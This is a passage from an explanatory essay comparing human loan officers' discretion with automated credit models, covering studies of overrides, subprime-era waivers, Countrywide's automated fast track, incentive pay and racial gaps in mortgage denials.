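Sharing a hometown with a borrower seems to have made officers too lenient, though it might be expected to help them judge the borrower's character. The last row covers complicated cases. Like the difficult car loans, these are probably where the AI, with more than 20,000 pieces of data, had the greatest advantage.

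In a set of comments with the same title as the paper, *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu identifies a serious problem. Nobody knows how much the company would have earned by following the AI, so Chen and colleagues had to calculate it, assuming that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. Suppose an officer doubles the recommended loan and the borrower defaults. The calculation assumes the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, so it leaves out much of the harm the officer did. For the same reason, it provides very little evidence about whether officers were right to approve the 61 percent that the AI would have refused.

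The study also omits rejected applicants because Chinese privacy rules prevent the company from keeping their records. Chen and colleagues say that officers rarely rejected anyone the AI had accepted. Liu thinks the missing cases could still make soft information look more useful than it is, since officers tend to approve a loan when they have heard something favourable. So the average gain of 0.2 percent is weak evidence for human judgement. The differences between circumstances are more informative, though they have some of the same problems.

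### How much of an adjustment is new information

An experienced lender who believes she is using special knowledge may instead be giving different weights to facts the bank already has. *Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) tests whether software can imitate bank managers. At a large US commercial bank, a statistical scorecard rates each business borrower from 1 (safest) to 15 (riskiest), and a manager can then change the rating. The data cover 37,449 ratings of 4,414 firms between 2010 and 2018.

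Managers often changed ratings, usually to mark a firm as riskier, and sometimes moved a firm's rating from 7 to 13. Machine-learning programs reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95 percent accuracy. The firms' finances had the most influence, while qualitative assessments, especially of how well a firm was run, had less.

This suggests that a computer could do much of what the managers did, though someone at the bank would still have to judge the quality of a firm's management for the program to use. The managers' ratings may also have been easier to copy because the average firm appears eight or nine times in the data. A program could match 95 percent of the ratings and still miss every "broken leg", an unusual fact that should override the model's prediction, because such cases are rare by definition.

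The study cannot show whether the managers' adjustments were right, because Harding and Vasconcelos deliberately ignored repayment. They had only 359 defaults to work with, and banks often renegotiate troubled business loans. A program that imitates a manager perfectly also imitates her mistakes, such as being too pessimistic about restaurants. The adjustments depended partly on which manager rated the firm, so personal habit probably played a part alongside knowledge.

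*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) studies LendingClub, a US platform for personal loans that used an algorithm to assess borrowers and chose some of them at random for human verification. Among borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, those reviewed by a person paid higher interest rates. The human adjustments also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's prediction.

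Higher interest can cause defaults because it makes a loan harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a disruption to LendingClub's funding in 2016 to separate this effect from borrowers' underlying risk, and concluded that the adjustments mostly reflected risks the algorithm had missed. They think reviewers interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm. A simpler possibility is that reviewers learned something new by checking the information, such as that an applicant had overstated his income. That would support having people verify applications, but it would not show that they are better than a model at weighing verified facts.

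### Getting people to use what they know

Soft information is useful only if someone makes the effort to gather it and think about it. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) describe a randomised trial they ran at a bank where committees used soft information to decide on small-business loans. They report that giving the committees credit scores made them more productive, reduced their managers' involvement in approvals and made lending more profitable.

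Better information does not fully explain the improvement. In one version of the trial, committees evaluated an application without the score but knew that it would become available afterwards. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the experiment, their output rose almost as much as that of committees that had the score from the start. The committees without the score had no new information about the applicant, so their members probably worked harder because they expected the score to reveal careless decisions.

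This result suggests that a model and a loan officer are not simply rivals, since a score can lead people to make better use of their own knowledge. It may not apply directly to mortgages, because the underwriter normally has the AUS recommendation before she starts and could simply follow it. The experiment measured how a score changes the work of people with discretion, but it did not test whether they were right when they departed from the score.

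### How far the results carry over to mortgages

None of these studies involved mortgages, and the results seem to depend on what a person can learn and how soon she finds out whether she was right:

| Lending | What the person learns beyond the data | When the outcome becomes clear | Effect of human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | Little | Often about two years | Worse than the machine |
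| Trade credit | A good deal, from regular dealings | A month or two | Better for obscure firms, worse where suppliers compete |
| Small-business loans in China | Something, from a short meeting and referrals | Often within a year | Mixed, and hard to measure |
| US mortgages | Usually little beyond documents | Often several years | No comparable experiment |

Like the auto lender's staff, a mortgage underwriter usually works only from a file, and she needs documents to justify an approval after a Refer. Kovac's hospital records can help him, but a loan officer's feeling that he is honest can't. Soft information usually has to be documented before it can justify such an approval, and a future model could perhaps read the document. An underwriter's vague doubts, however, can still contribute to a denial.

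An underwriter also gets little chance to learn from her mistakes. A supplier that trusts the wrong customer finds out in weeks and can cut the credit limit before the next order. A mortgage may default years after the underwriter approved it, when another company owns it and she may have changed jobs. Even if she hears about the default, she can't change the size of the loan.

In principle, mortgages are large enough to justify human review. The average supplier in the trade-credit experiment had more than 7,000 customers and could not investigate each one every month, but on a $285,000 mortgage, a few hours of checking cost little compared with the possible loss. However, a lender that sells the loan keeps only part of that risk, so it may spend less on investigation than the full risk would justify.

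Overrides also depend on how easy or costly they are to make. Credit2B's slider let suppliers easily adjust the recommendation up or down, and they made some large increases. In mortgages, denying an accepted applicant costs the lender less than approving a referred one, so underwriters are likely to approve a referred applicant only on strong evidence but may deny an accepted one on much weaker grounds. Meehl's worry about imaginary broken legs, that people will override a model because of exceptions that aren't real, applies mostly to those denials.

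For an ordinary salaried applicant, the car-loan experiment is probably the best guide, though a mortgage underwriter doesn't negotiate prices with a dealer and her borrowers default far less often. The results of the FHA's 2016 rule change support the same conclusion.

The trade-credit result may apply better to people whose finances are hard to see in standard data, such as a self-employed builder with irregular income and no credit cards, but only if someone at the lender knows the builder or his business. The research by Jiang, Lee and Maingi, in which local loan officers rejected fewer applicants without an increase in defaults, suggests that lenders sometimes have this kind of knowledge. But in a mortgage office, the person who has it is usually the loan officer, who has no say in the credit decision and often earns more if the loan goes through, so the underwriter has good reason to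 ask for proof.

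## What did discretion do during the subprime boom?

During the US housing boom of the mid-2000s, many of the people who could approve exceptions to mortgage guidelines stood to gain by doing so. Between January 2006 and June 2007, Wall Street banks accepted about one in nine of the mortgages in a large set of samples even though outside reviewers had found grounds to reject them. According to the government lawyers who sued the lender Countrywide, it made the opposite mistake later in 2007 by removing underwriters from one of its lending operations and relying on an automated system's Accept, which was based on data entered by unqualified clerks.

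Many of the boom's worst loans were *subprime*, meaning they went to people with weak credit records, and most of these bypassed the government-related channels. A lender typically sold them in pools to a bank, which turned each pool into securities and sold those to investors. In the earlier example, a lender that earned $5,000 on a good loan and lost $60,000 on a bad one had reason to refuse anyone with more than a one in thirteen chance of default. If that lender could pass nearly all of the $60,000 loss to someone else, it would make money by approving almost anyone.

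### Who accepted the rejected loans

Before buying a pool of mortgages, a bank usually had a sample of the loans checked. Clayton Holdings, a major provider of these checks, compared each sampled loan with the lender's guidelines and any stricter standards the bank had set. The borrowers already had their mortgages, so the checks were meant to help the bank decide whether to buy the loans.

Vicki Beal, a senior vice president at Clayton, explained the grades to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis (*Testimony of Vicki Beal*, 2010). A grade 1 loan met the guidelines. A grade 2 loan did not, but had enough other strengths to compensate, such as a high income that offset a high LTV. A grade 3 loan failed the guidelines and lacked enough strengths to compensate. The bank could waive the objection to a grade 3 loan and buy it anyway, and Clayton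 then recorded it as 2W.

Clayton reviewed more than 911,000 loans over those eighteen months, and 54 percent met the guidelines (grade 1), according to HousingWire's *Rating agencies disregarded mortgage quality risks, former Clayton exec says*. *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, puts grades 1 and 2 together at 72 percent, so about 18 percent must have been grade 2. Clayton rejected the other 28 percent, and the banks waived in 39 percent of those, or roughly 100,000 loans.

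| Bank | Clayton rejected (share of all loans) | Bank accepted anyway (share of all loans) | Bank accepted anyway (share of rejected loans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 42% | 13% | 31% |
| Credit Suisse | 32% | 11% | 33% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 17% | 50% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 7% | 29% |
| JP Morgan | 27% | 14% | 51% |
| Lehman Brothers | 26% | 10% | 37% |
| Merrill Lynch | 23% | 7% | 32% |
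| UBS | 20% | 6% | 33% |
| Washington Mutual | 27% | 8% | 29% |
| All banks in the sample | 28% | 11% | 39% |

JP Morgan and Deutsche Bank waived in about half of the loans that Clayton rejected. Citigroup waived in a smaller share than average, but Clayton rejected so many of its loans that it still accepted more rejected loans than most banks did. Clayton executives told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that Deutsche Bank had Clayton mark more loans as serious exceptions so that the bank could review them itself, which would raise both its rejections and its waivers.

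Keith Johnson, then Clayton's president, thought that banks often waived loans in to stay on good terms with the lender, which might otherwise sell its next pool to a competitor. Rejecting a loan did not necessarily keep it out of the market. Fremont Investment & Loan's former risk manager told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the company put rejected loans into later pools until buyers had turned them down three times.

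### How bad the waived loans were

Some waivers were reasonable. Beal gave the example of a borrower with a score of 640 where the guidelines required 650, which is far less serious than a stated income that nobody in the borrower's job could earn. She also testified that banks added their own stricter standards as lenders' guidelines loosened. Stricter standards lead to more rejections, some of which a bank may sensibly reverse on a second look. The rating agency Moody's similarly told the Commission that a loan pool with many waivers of tight standards can be safer than one with no waivers of loose standards.

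The percentages also may not represent the whole pools. Clients generally picked 10 to 20 percent of a pool for review, sometimes at random and sometimes because the loans looked risky, and they usually did not tell Clayton which method they had used. The Commission reasoned that the unsampled loans probably had similar defects at the same rate. That inference is reasonable for a random sample, but it overstates the defect rate if the client picked loans that looked risky.

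The figures from these reviews show that banks set aside their own reviewers' objections on a very large scale, and Johnson's testimony provides a motive unrelated to the borrowers. The figures do not include repayment, so they cannot show whether the waived loans did worse than the others.

HousingWire counted the grade 2 loans among the "bad loans", which seems wrong if their compensating strengths were real. A due-diligence reviewer's deposition, which appears in The Big Picture's *Why the Banks Were Thrilled About $8.5B Settlement* (2013), gives reason to doubt that they always were. He said that approving loans outside the guidelines was pervasive at both Clayton and a competitor, Watterson Prime, and that when a borrower's income was inadequate, clients would tell reviewers to find something to compensate for it. This is one account from a lawsuit, but if it is right, some of the 18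 percent were waivers recorded as grade 2 loans.

Witnesses described similar pressure inside the banks and lenders, where people with more authority overruled staff who had examined loan files and objected. Richard Bowen, who supervised underwriters at Citigroup, testified that a chief risk officer changed large numbers of their decisions on subprime purchases from "turn down" to "approved". A former fraud analyst at Wells Fargo told the Commission that the bank funded at least half of the loans she flagged, over her objections. New Century, once the second-largest subprime lender, dissolved the department that had reported severe underwriting errors.

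### Countrywide's fast track

Countrywide's Full Spectrum Lending division made subprime loans until that market collapsed in 2007. It then switched to prime loans for sale to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to Davis Polk's *2d Cir. Reverses 1.3B Penalty Finding That Countrywide Did Not Defraud Government* (2016). From August 2007 to May 2008, it used a process called the High Speed Swim Lane, or "Hustle". The case therefore concerns the aftermath of the subprime boom, though it involves many of the same practices.

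Clerks called loan processors entered each application into CLUES, Countrywide's automated underwriting system. If CLUES returned an Accept, no underwriter was involved in the loan, according to Mortgage Daily's account of the government's complaint. This applied even to *stated-income* loans, where the lender took the applicant's word for their income. The government alleged that Countrywide had previously thought the clerks unqualified even to answer borrowers' questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sues BofA, calling loan fraud ‘brazen’* (2012). The Associated Press (2012) reported that the clerks also no longer had to fill in a worksheet that helped them judge whether a stated income was reasonable.

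According to the government, the Hustle removed much of the checking as well as the human judgement. By contrast, lenders still had to verify borrowers' jobs and pay after the FHA dropped its human-review rule in 2016.

The government sued in 2012, and the next year a jury found Countrywide and Rebecca Mairone, the executive who ran the programme, liable for fraud. In *United States of America ex rel. Edward O'Donnell*, Rakoff (2014) ordered Bank of America, which had bought Countrywide, to pay $1,267,491,770 and Mairone to pay $1 million.

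A federal appeals court reversed the judgment in May 2016. Countrywide had promised in its contracts to deliver investment-quality loans. The court held that breaking this promise was fraud only if the government could prove that Countrywide had no intention of keeping it when it signed, as Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit* (2016) explains. Knowingly delivering bad loans later was at most a deliberate breach of contract. According to Midpage's summary of the decision, *United States Ex Rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc*, the government had presented evidence of poor loans and internal warnings, but none about intent at signing. The court did not find that the loans were sound or that the process was good.

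The trial also did not settle how much harm came from removing the underwriters. Countrywide wanted to show the jury that loans made outside the Hustle were just as bad, but the judge excluded that evidence. In *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee*, Bharara, Armand and colleagues (2015) argued that the Hustle had caused a steep drop in quality, and that a comparison with Countrywide's other loans was irrelevant to whether the company had committed fraud. The comparison may be legally irrelevant, but it is the one that would show what the underwriters had contributed. If Countrywide was right about its other loans, its underwriters may not have been stopping many bad loans even before the Hustle.

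### How a model can depend on the people it replaces

A lender can keep all its underwriters and still stop screening borrowers carefully. Rajan, Seru and Vig argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015) that this happens when lenders can sell their loans. A lender that keeps its loans loses money if a borrower defaults, so it has reason to collect soft information, such as whether the borrower's job is secure. Once it can sell its loans to investors who see only the recorded data, it stops collecting soft information because the effort earns it nothing. Investors will pay the same for two loans with the same credit score and LTV, even if the lender knows that one borrower is about to lose his job.

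Suppose 100 applicants have identical scores and LTVs. Half have secure jobs and a 5 percent chance of default, while the other half have insecure jobs and a 20 percent chance. A careful lender approves all 50 of the first group but only ten of the second, so it expects 4.5 defaults on 60 loans, or 7.5 percent. A statistician who fits a model to those loans will conclude that people with this score and LTV default 7.5 percent of the time. If the lender then stops asking about jobs and approves everyone, it can expect 12.5 defaults on 100 loans. The model still predicts 7.5 percent, because the applicants' scores and LTVs are the same as before.

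Rajan and colleagues looked for this pattern in securitized subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006, starting with interest rates. A lender that knows more about its borrowers than investors do should charge different rates to people who look the same on paper. Credit scores and LTVs explained less than a tenth of the variation in rates at the start of the period and about half by the end. Lenders had come to set rates largely on the information investors could see.

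They then fitted a default model to loans from the early years, when lenders sold fewer of them, and used it to forecast defaults on later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and its errors were largest where soft information should matter most, among borrowers with low credit scores, high loan-to-value ratios and little documentation of their income.

Falling house prices could produce a similar pattern, since borrowers with little equity are the first to owe more than their homes are worth. Amromin and Paulson (2009), as summarised by Courchane, Kiefer and Zorn in *Underwriting Standards, Loan Products and Performance* (2013), attribute the rise in defaults firmly to falling prices. They found that standards declined between 2004 and 2007, but not by enough to explain the defaults. But they also found that more pessimistic assumptions about house prices, of the kind people might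 have made at the time, would not have improved the forecasts much. Both explanations are probably partly right. The change in how lenders set interest rates is better evidence for the argument about soft information, because it appeared while house prices were still rising.

The argument also makes it harder to compare underwriters with a model. Lenders fit their models to loans that people approved, so a model may look accurate partly because underwriters have already rejected applicants whose problems don't appear in the data. Its accuracy could fall if underwriters stopped doing this. Delinquency did not detectably rise in the FHA's 2016 experience, which suggests that the effect can be small where lenders still verify documents. Many subprime lenders had stopped verifying them.

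### The dispute over 620

Subprime lenders found it easier to sell loans to borrowers with credit scores of 620 or more, although borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues used this cutoff to measure the value of screening, comparing low-documentation loans on either side of it. Loans just above the cutoff defaulted about 10 to 25 percent more often, even though the borrowers had slightly better scores. The researchers concluded that lenders took less care over loans they could easily sell.

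In *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014), Bubb and Kaufman argue instead that lenders adopted the cutoff because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised them in the 1990s to look harder at applicants with scores below 620. If so, lenders would have been more careful below the line whether or not they planned to sell the loan, and the jump in defaults would not show that selling loans made them careless.

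Both sides agree that lenders scrutinised applicants with credit scores just below 620 more closely than nearly identical applicants just above it, and that the loans they made just below 620 defaulted less often. This is some of the best evidence that human screening can reduce mortgage defaults. It does not show that the extra scrutiny was worthwhile, because lenders also made far fewer loans just below 620, and nobody knows how many of the applicants they turned away would have repaid.

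### Pay, targets and the second attempt

Targets can change the decisions of otherwise competent people. Tzioumis and Gee (2013), in *Nonlinear Incentives and Mortgage Officers' Decisions*, studied loan officers at a US bank whose pay depended partly on reaching a monthly volume. The officers processed applications faster and approved more of them as the end of the month approached. Pay may not explain all of the rush, since some borrowers prefer to close at the end of a month to save on prepaid interest, but an officer's shortfall against the target does not change an applicant's credit risk.

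Agarwal and Ben-David report a more direct test of incentives in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2012). A large US bank switched some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay by volume and kept the others on salary. Those paid by volume approved about 30 percent more loans, and default rates rose by nearly as much. These were business loans, not mortgages, but because the experiment changed only the officers' pay, it is better evidence about incentives than data from the subprime boom.

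Taking away the officers' discretion might not solve the problem, because they may still control what goes into the model. Suppose a clerk enters Paul Kovac's monthly income as $7,500 instead of $6,000. His debts of $2,700 then give him a DTI of 36 percent instead of 45, and the AUS may accept him. The record would show no override, only that the lender followed the recommendation.

In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied a bank that based its lending decisions on recorded data alone and paid its loan officers by volume. When an application's first score fell short of the cutoff, officers often changed the inputs and ran it again. When the bank moved the cutoff, the scores that prompted repeat attempts shifted with it. Borrowers whose applications took more attempts were more likely to default than their final scores implied.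 Honest corrections would have made the scores more accurate, so this pattern suggests that officers were often altering the figures to get loans approved.

The government alleged that managers at Countrywide encouraged employees to change the numbers when the automated system raised a flag, and that bonuses depended solely on how many loans employees produced, according to an Associated Press report on the complaint. The appeals court did not rule on whether this was true. A history of underwriting from Duke University describes falsified incomes and inflated appraisals as common ways to get a loan through an automated system in those years. It also quotes a former mortgage banker who recalled that lenders asked borrowers for fewer documents once the software no longer required them, which left less in the file to contradict a false figure.

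### An informed exception and a sales exception

An informed exception is based on a fact about the borrower. Kovac's underwriter approves him after a Refer because hospital records explain his late payments, and another underwriter could check her reasoning against the same records. Underwriters make sales exceptions for the lender's business reasons, such as a monthly target or a seller that might take its loans elsewhere, which are not evidence of whether the borrower will repay.

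A justified exception and one made to meet a sales target can look identical in a single file. An underwriter can usually find a compensating strength, such as a long career or some savings, and one with a target to meet may sincerely believe that it matters. Investors could not tell the difference either. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that prospectuses typically warned that a substantial number of the loans would be exceptions with compensating factors, but did not report how many loans the bank had accepted by waiver after reviewers rejected them. A loan officer on commission may also know something useful about a borrower, so a motive to sell does not prove that a decision was bad.

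It is easier to tell whether exceptions reflect real knowledge about borrowers by looking across many decisions. If they do, they should not bunch at the end of the month or become more common when a seller has other bidders. The people who make them should sometimes use what they learn to refuse a loan, and borrowers approved as exceptions should default less often than the model predicted. In the studies of volume-based pay and repeated attempts, the loans turned out worse.

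A lender or buyer can run these checks only if somebody records who approved each exception, when and why. Clayton began recording some of this in late 2005, using codes for each type of exception and a separate mark for a client's waiver. Johnson told the Commission that he offered the results to the credit rating agencies, which called the data great but did not want them. He presumed that using the data would have led to lower ratings and lost business.

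## Do overrides make lending more or less fair?

An override can be reasonable for one borrower and still be part of an unfair pattern if underwriters look harder for reasons to approve some people than others. In 2018 and 2019, among applicants the automated system had accepted, lenders were more likely to deny minority applicants than White ones. Among those it had not accepted, lenders were more likely to approve White applicants. Most of the difference disappears when researchers compare people with similar finances. A gap of about two percentage points remains for Black applicants, and it is unclear how much of that is due to discrimination.

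### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

Suppose Paul Kovac is White, and a Black applicant at the same lender has an identical file, including the late payments. The underwriter asks Kovac why he paid late, learns that he was in hospital, and approves him. She denies the Black applicant without asking. This is *disparate treatment*, which means treating similar applicants differently because of race. Bhutta and colleagues count it as discrimination whether she dislikes Black applicants or assumes that they are riskier in ways the file doesn't show, and it is illegal in both cases.

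Suppose the lender requires every borrower to have three months of mortgage payments in savings. If Black applicants have less wealth on average, the lender will turn away a larger share of them. This is a *disparate impact*, and its legality depends largely on whether the rule serves a real business need, such as preventing defaults.

Individual overrides can treat similar applicants differently, while overlays, the extra requirements a lender adds, are mostly unfair when they fall harder on one group. If lenders had to follow the automated underwriting system, an underwriter could not excuse one applicant's late payments and hold similar ones against another. But any rule in the software that fell harder on one group would still do so.

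### Boston in 1990

Before automated underwriting, people decided almost every application that had a flaw. In 1990, lenders in Boston denied Black and Hispanic applicants nearly three times as often as White applicants, a gap of 18 percentage points. The lenders attributed the gap to credit histories, debts and down payments, which the public records left out.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked the lenders for the missing information on all their Black and Hispanic applicants and a random sample of 3,300 White applicants. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996) found that this information accounted for more than half of the gap in rejection rates, but just over eight percentage points remained. Lenders rejected 28 percent of the minority applicants and would have rejected 20 percent of White applicants with the same characteristics, according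 to a summary by the Boston Fed (2020).

An early version of the paper by Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) explains how discretion could have produced this result. Minority applicants with no flaws in their credentials had a 97 percent chance of approval. But more than four in five borrowers had at least one flaw, and more than half of the applications exceeded a standard benchmark for housing costs or total debts. Lenders could excuse a flaw if they found a strength to offset it, and they seemed more willing to do so for White applicants.

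A bank examiner reading individual files would probably have missed this pattern. Most denied applicants had a real flaw, so most denials looked justified, and the denied minority applicants had weaker finances on average than the denied White ones. The pattern became visible only when researchers combined applications from many lenders. The study had critics, but according to a later reply, *Mortgage Lending in Boston?*, many lenders reviewed their practices because of it and regulators changed their examinations.

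### Who gets the benefit of an override

Bhutta and colleagues took up the same question with the 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, and this time there was an AUS recommendation to compare with each decision. They report how often lenders denied each group, how often the AUS did not accept it, and how often the two disagreed. Those three figures are enough to estimate how often lenders reversed each kind of recommendation:

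| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender denied | 8% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| AUS did not accept | 5% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Lender denied, among those the AUS accepted | 6% | 11% | 8% | 7% |
| Lender approved, among those the AUS did not accept | 50% | 39% | 43% | 30% |

The figures in the last row are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. The White figure could be from 39 to 61 percent, and the Black figure from 35 to 43 percent. Using the full data, Bhutta and colleagues confirm that both patterns remain after adjusting for recorded risk. Among applicants with similar finances, lenders were more likely to deny minority applicants than White applicants after an Accept, and less likely to approve them without one.

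Some of these reversals come from failed checks and not from overrides. To see how much of the gap might reflect unequal treatment, the researchers compared increasingly similar applicants. The first three rows of the next table give the difference from the White denial rate in percentage points, and the last row gives the equivalent difference in the AUS's own results:

| Comparison | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
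|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Applicants with the same AUS result | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Also similar in score, DTI, LTV, income, loan size, county, month and lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| AUS results for applicants similar in those recorded facts | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The figures in the third row are *excess denials*, the gap that remains after researchers account for the risk factors they can measure. For the roughly 676,000 Black applicants in the sample, a gap of two percentage points amounts to about 13,500 additional denials in two years.

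The gap in denial rates has still shrunk considerably since the Boston study, which found that lenders were 40 percent more likely to reject a minority applicant than a similar White one (28 percent against 20). In 2018 and 2019, they were about 12 percent more likely to reject a Black applicant than a similar White one (18 percent against 16). Bhutta and colleagues attribute the change to better compliance with fair-lending law. Automated underwriting also spread over this period and left less to discretion, and comparing the two studies can't separate these causes. The Boston study also covers a single city and combines Black and Hispanic applicants, while the later study covers the whole country.

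Overrides contribute little to the gap in approval rates between Black and White applicants. If lenders had followed the automated underwriting system (AUS), the gap would have been 8.5 percentage points instead of 9.1. They would have approved more people in both groups, though some of those approvals would have relied on incorrect incomes or property values. Most of the gap comes from differences in credit scores, debts and down payments, which Bhutta and colleagues note may themselves reflect earlier discrimination, for instance in employment.

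Estimates that leave out credit scores are much larger. The news outlet The Markup analysed more than two million conventional mortgage applications from 2019 and found that lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than financially comparable White ones. Its reporters controlled for DTI and LTV, but the public data contained neither credit scores nor AUS results, as one of them explained in Marketplace's *How mortgage algorithms perpetuate racial disparity in home lending*. In the confidential data, the average score was 685 for Black applicants and 726 for White ones. But the reporter was right that scores don't explain the whole difference.

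### Using a race-blind model to find hidden risk

Excess denials might reflect discrimination or risks that lenders can see but researchers can't. Bhutta and colleagues used the AUS, which can't consider race, to look for such risks. If Black applicants receive fewer Accepts than White applicants with the same recorded finances, the reason must be data that the AUS uses but the HMDA records lack, such as savings.

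Black applicants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to receive an Accept than similar White applicants. The difference was widest among people with low credit scores, where lenders' excess denials were also highest. So a lender with a stricter savings rule than the AUS would deny more Black applicants even if it treated everyone alike.

If that is what happened, the gap should be larger at lenders with tougher rules. Black excess denials averaged 3.8 points at the third of large lenders that treated White applicants most strictly and 0.7 points at the most lenient third. Black applicants to strict lenders did not look riskier than those to lenient lenders in their recorded finances or AUS results. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that hidden risk explains at least part of the two-point gap, which therefore overstates unequal treatment.

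That conclusion is reasonable, but bias could produce the same pattern. Suppose every lender denies Black applicants 25 percent more often than otherwise identical White ones. A lenient lender that denies 4 percent of White applicants will deny 5 percent of Black ones, a gap of one percentage point. A strict lender that denies 16 percent of White applicants will deny 20 percent of Black ones, a gap of four points. The gap grows with strictness even though discrimination accounts for all of it. A lender that often departs from the AUS also gives its underwriters more opportunities to favour someone.

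The results for Hispanic and Asian applicants are harder to explain by hidden risk. The AUS gave them almost the same recommendations as White applicants with the same recorded finances, so the data it uses showed little sign of extra risk. Lenders still denied them more often, and the gaps were largest at strict lenders. If hidden risk is responsible, it must involve something the AUS doesn't use or information that changed when the lender checked it, and a race-blind model can't detect either.

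Lenders often attributed excess denials to incomplete applications or information they could not verify, especially for Hispanic and Asian applicants, which suggests that the problem arises at the checking stage. Some applicants' income may be harder to document, and lenders may have given some applicants less help. In a national survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays. Unequal service can lead to a denial that looks proper in the file if an applicant gives up on the paperwork or misses a deadline.

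Lenders also cited credit history and DTI for a sizeable share of Black excess denials, even though the comparison held credit scores and DTI nearly constant. This could have an innocent explanation, since a score doesn't capture everything in a credit report and a lender with several reasons for a denial has to report only one. But Bhutta and colleagues think regulators should perhaps look more closely at any lender that cites credit history more often for Black applicants than for White applicants with identical scores.

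Unequal help could also affect what goes into the AUS. If a loan officer documents a second job for one applicant and doesn't ask another about his, the second applicant will have a higher recorded DTI and may look like a worse risk. Bhutta and colleagues checked for this by comparing the income borrowers reported in the survey with the income their lenders had recorded. Minority borrowers were no more likely than White borrowers to report more income than the lender had recorded. This is reassuring, but the survey leaves out everyone whose application failed.

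A formula that ignores race can still misestimate risk. If credit reports are less accurate for some groups, the AUS's risk estimates will be wrong for more of their members, and researchers who use its results to measure risk they can't observe will reproduce those errors.

### Lenders that never meet the applicant

Bhutta and colleagues found that Black excess denials were about 3.9 percentage points at fintech lenders, which take applications online and don't deal with borrowers in person, compared with 2.0 at other lenders. Hispanic and Asian excess denials were about the same at both. If biased individuals cause excess denials, the gap ought to be smaller at fintech lenders.

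Black applicants to fintech lenders did not have unusually poor AUS results for their recorded finances, so hidden risk that the AUS detects does not explain the difference. These lenders also deny more people overall, and their rules may be stricter. Applicants with awkward documents may also do worse when nobody is there to help. The finding is evidence against face-to-face prejudice as the main cause, but it doesn't show that automation is biased, because an online lender may still have human underwriters.

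The evidence on interest rates at fintech lenders is also mixed. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year. The gap was about as large at fintech lenders as at others on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller on FHA loans made between 2009 and 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

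These results don't contradict the finding on denials, because a lender can approve everyone by the same standard and still charge some people more. Bartlett and colleagues estimated a gap in denials of 7 to 10 percentage points, much larger than the two-point estimate, but Bhutta and colleagues note that this larger estimate doesn't account for credit scores. In their own data, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid rates only 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points higher than similar White borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Such small differences can add up to a large sum across millions of mortgages.

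### A gap that disappears at the end of the month

Mortgage applications arrive at a steady pace, but about half of all loans close in the last week of the month. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, found that in the first week, the approval rate for Black applicants was 2.4 percentage points lower than for White applicants with similar credit scores, debts, down payments and AUS results. In the last week, the gap was approximately zero.

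Their preferred explanation is that loan officers' pay and job security often depend on monthly volume. An officer can't approve a loan, but she can chase a missing document or get an error on a credit report corrected, and she has more reason to do so near the end of the month. Consistent with this, the gap narrowed by up to a point more when an officer had closed relatively few loans the month before. It also narrowed by about a point more at lenders where officers with low volumes tended to leave.

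Loans that Black borrowers closed in the last week of the month tended to perform relatively better than those closed earlier, according to an analysis of loans made up to 2018. Approvals that bunched around a target were a warning sign during the subprime boom, but if officers had been pushing through bad applications in this case, the late-month loans should have performed worse. The result suggests that lenders turn away some good Black applicants whose files would have passed with more work.

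However, the data give the decision date only for denied applications. For successful applications, they give the day the loan closed, not the day an underwriter approved it. A gap could therefore appear and vanish without any change in lenders' decisions.

Suppose a lender considers 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants a month, approves 900 from each group, and sends each group 25 denials a week. Black borrowers face more delays, so only 150 of their loans close in the first week, against 180 for White borrowers. If only closed loans and denials are counted, the approval rate that week appears to be 85.7 percent for Black applicants (150 of 175) and 87.8 percent for White applicants (180 of 205). In the last week, after the delayed loans come through, 450 Black and 360 White borrowers close, and the rates become 94.7 and 93.5 percent. The gap has reversed, though the lender approved the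 same share of both groups.

Giacoletti and colleagues test whether borrowers' preferences could explain the pattern. Black borrowers responded no more than others to the prepaid interest saved by closing late in the month. The gap also narrowed for people refinancing, who have no move to arrange. They estimate that borrowers' preferences account for less than half of the change. But these tests don't rule out delays on the lender's side, and in the paper's survey data Black borrowers were 7 percentage points more likely to report a delayed closing. Pressure on loan officers might speed up closings without changing who gets a loan. The better repayment record is harder to explain by timing alone, and it is the best reason to think that some decisions changed too.

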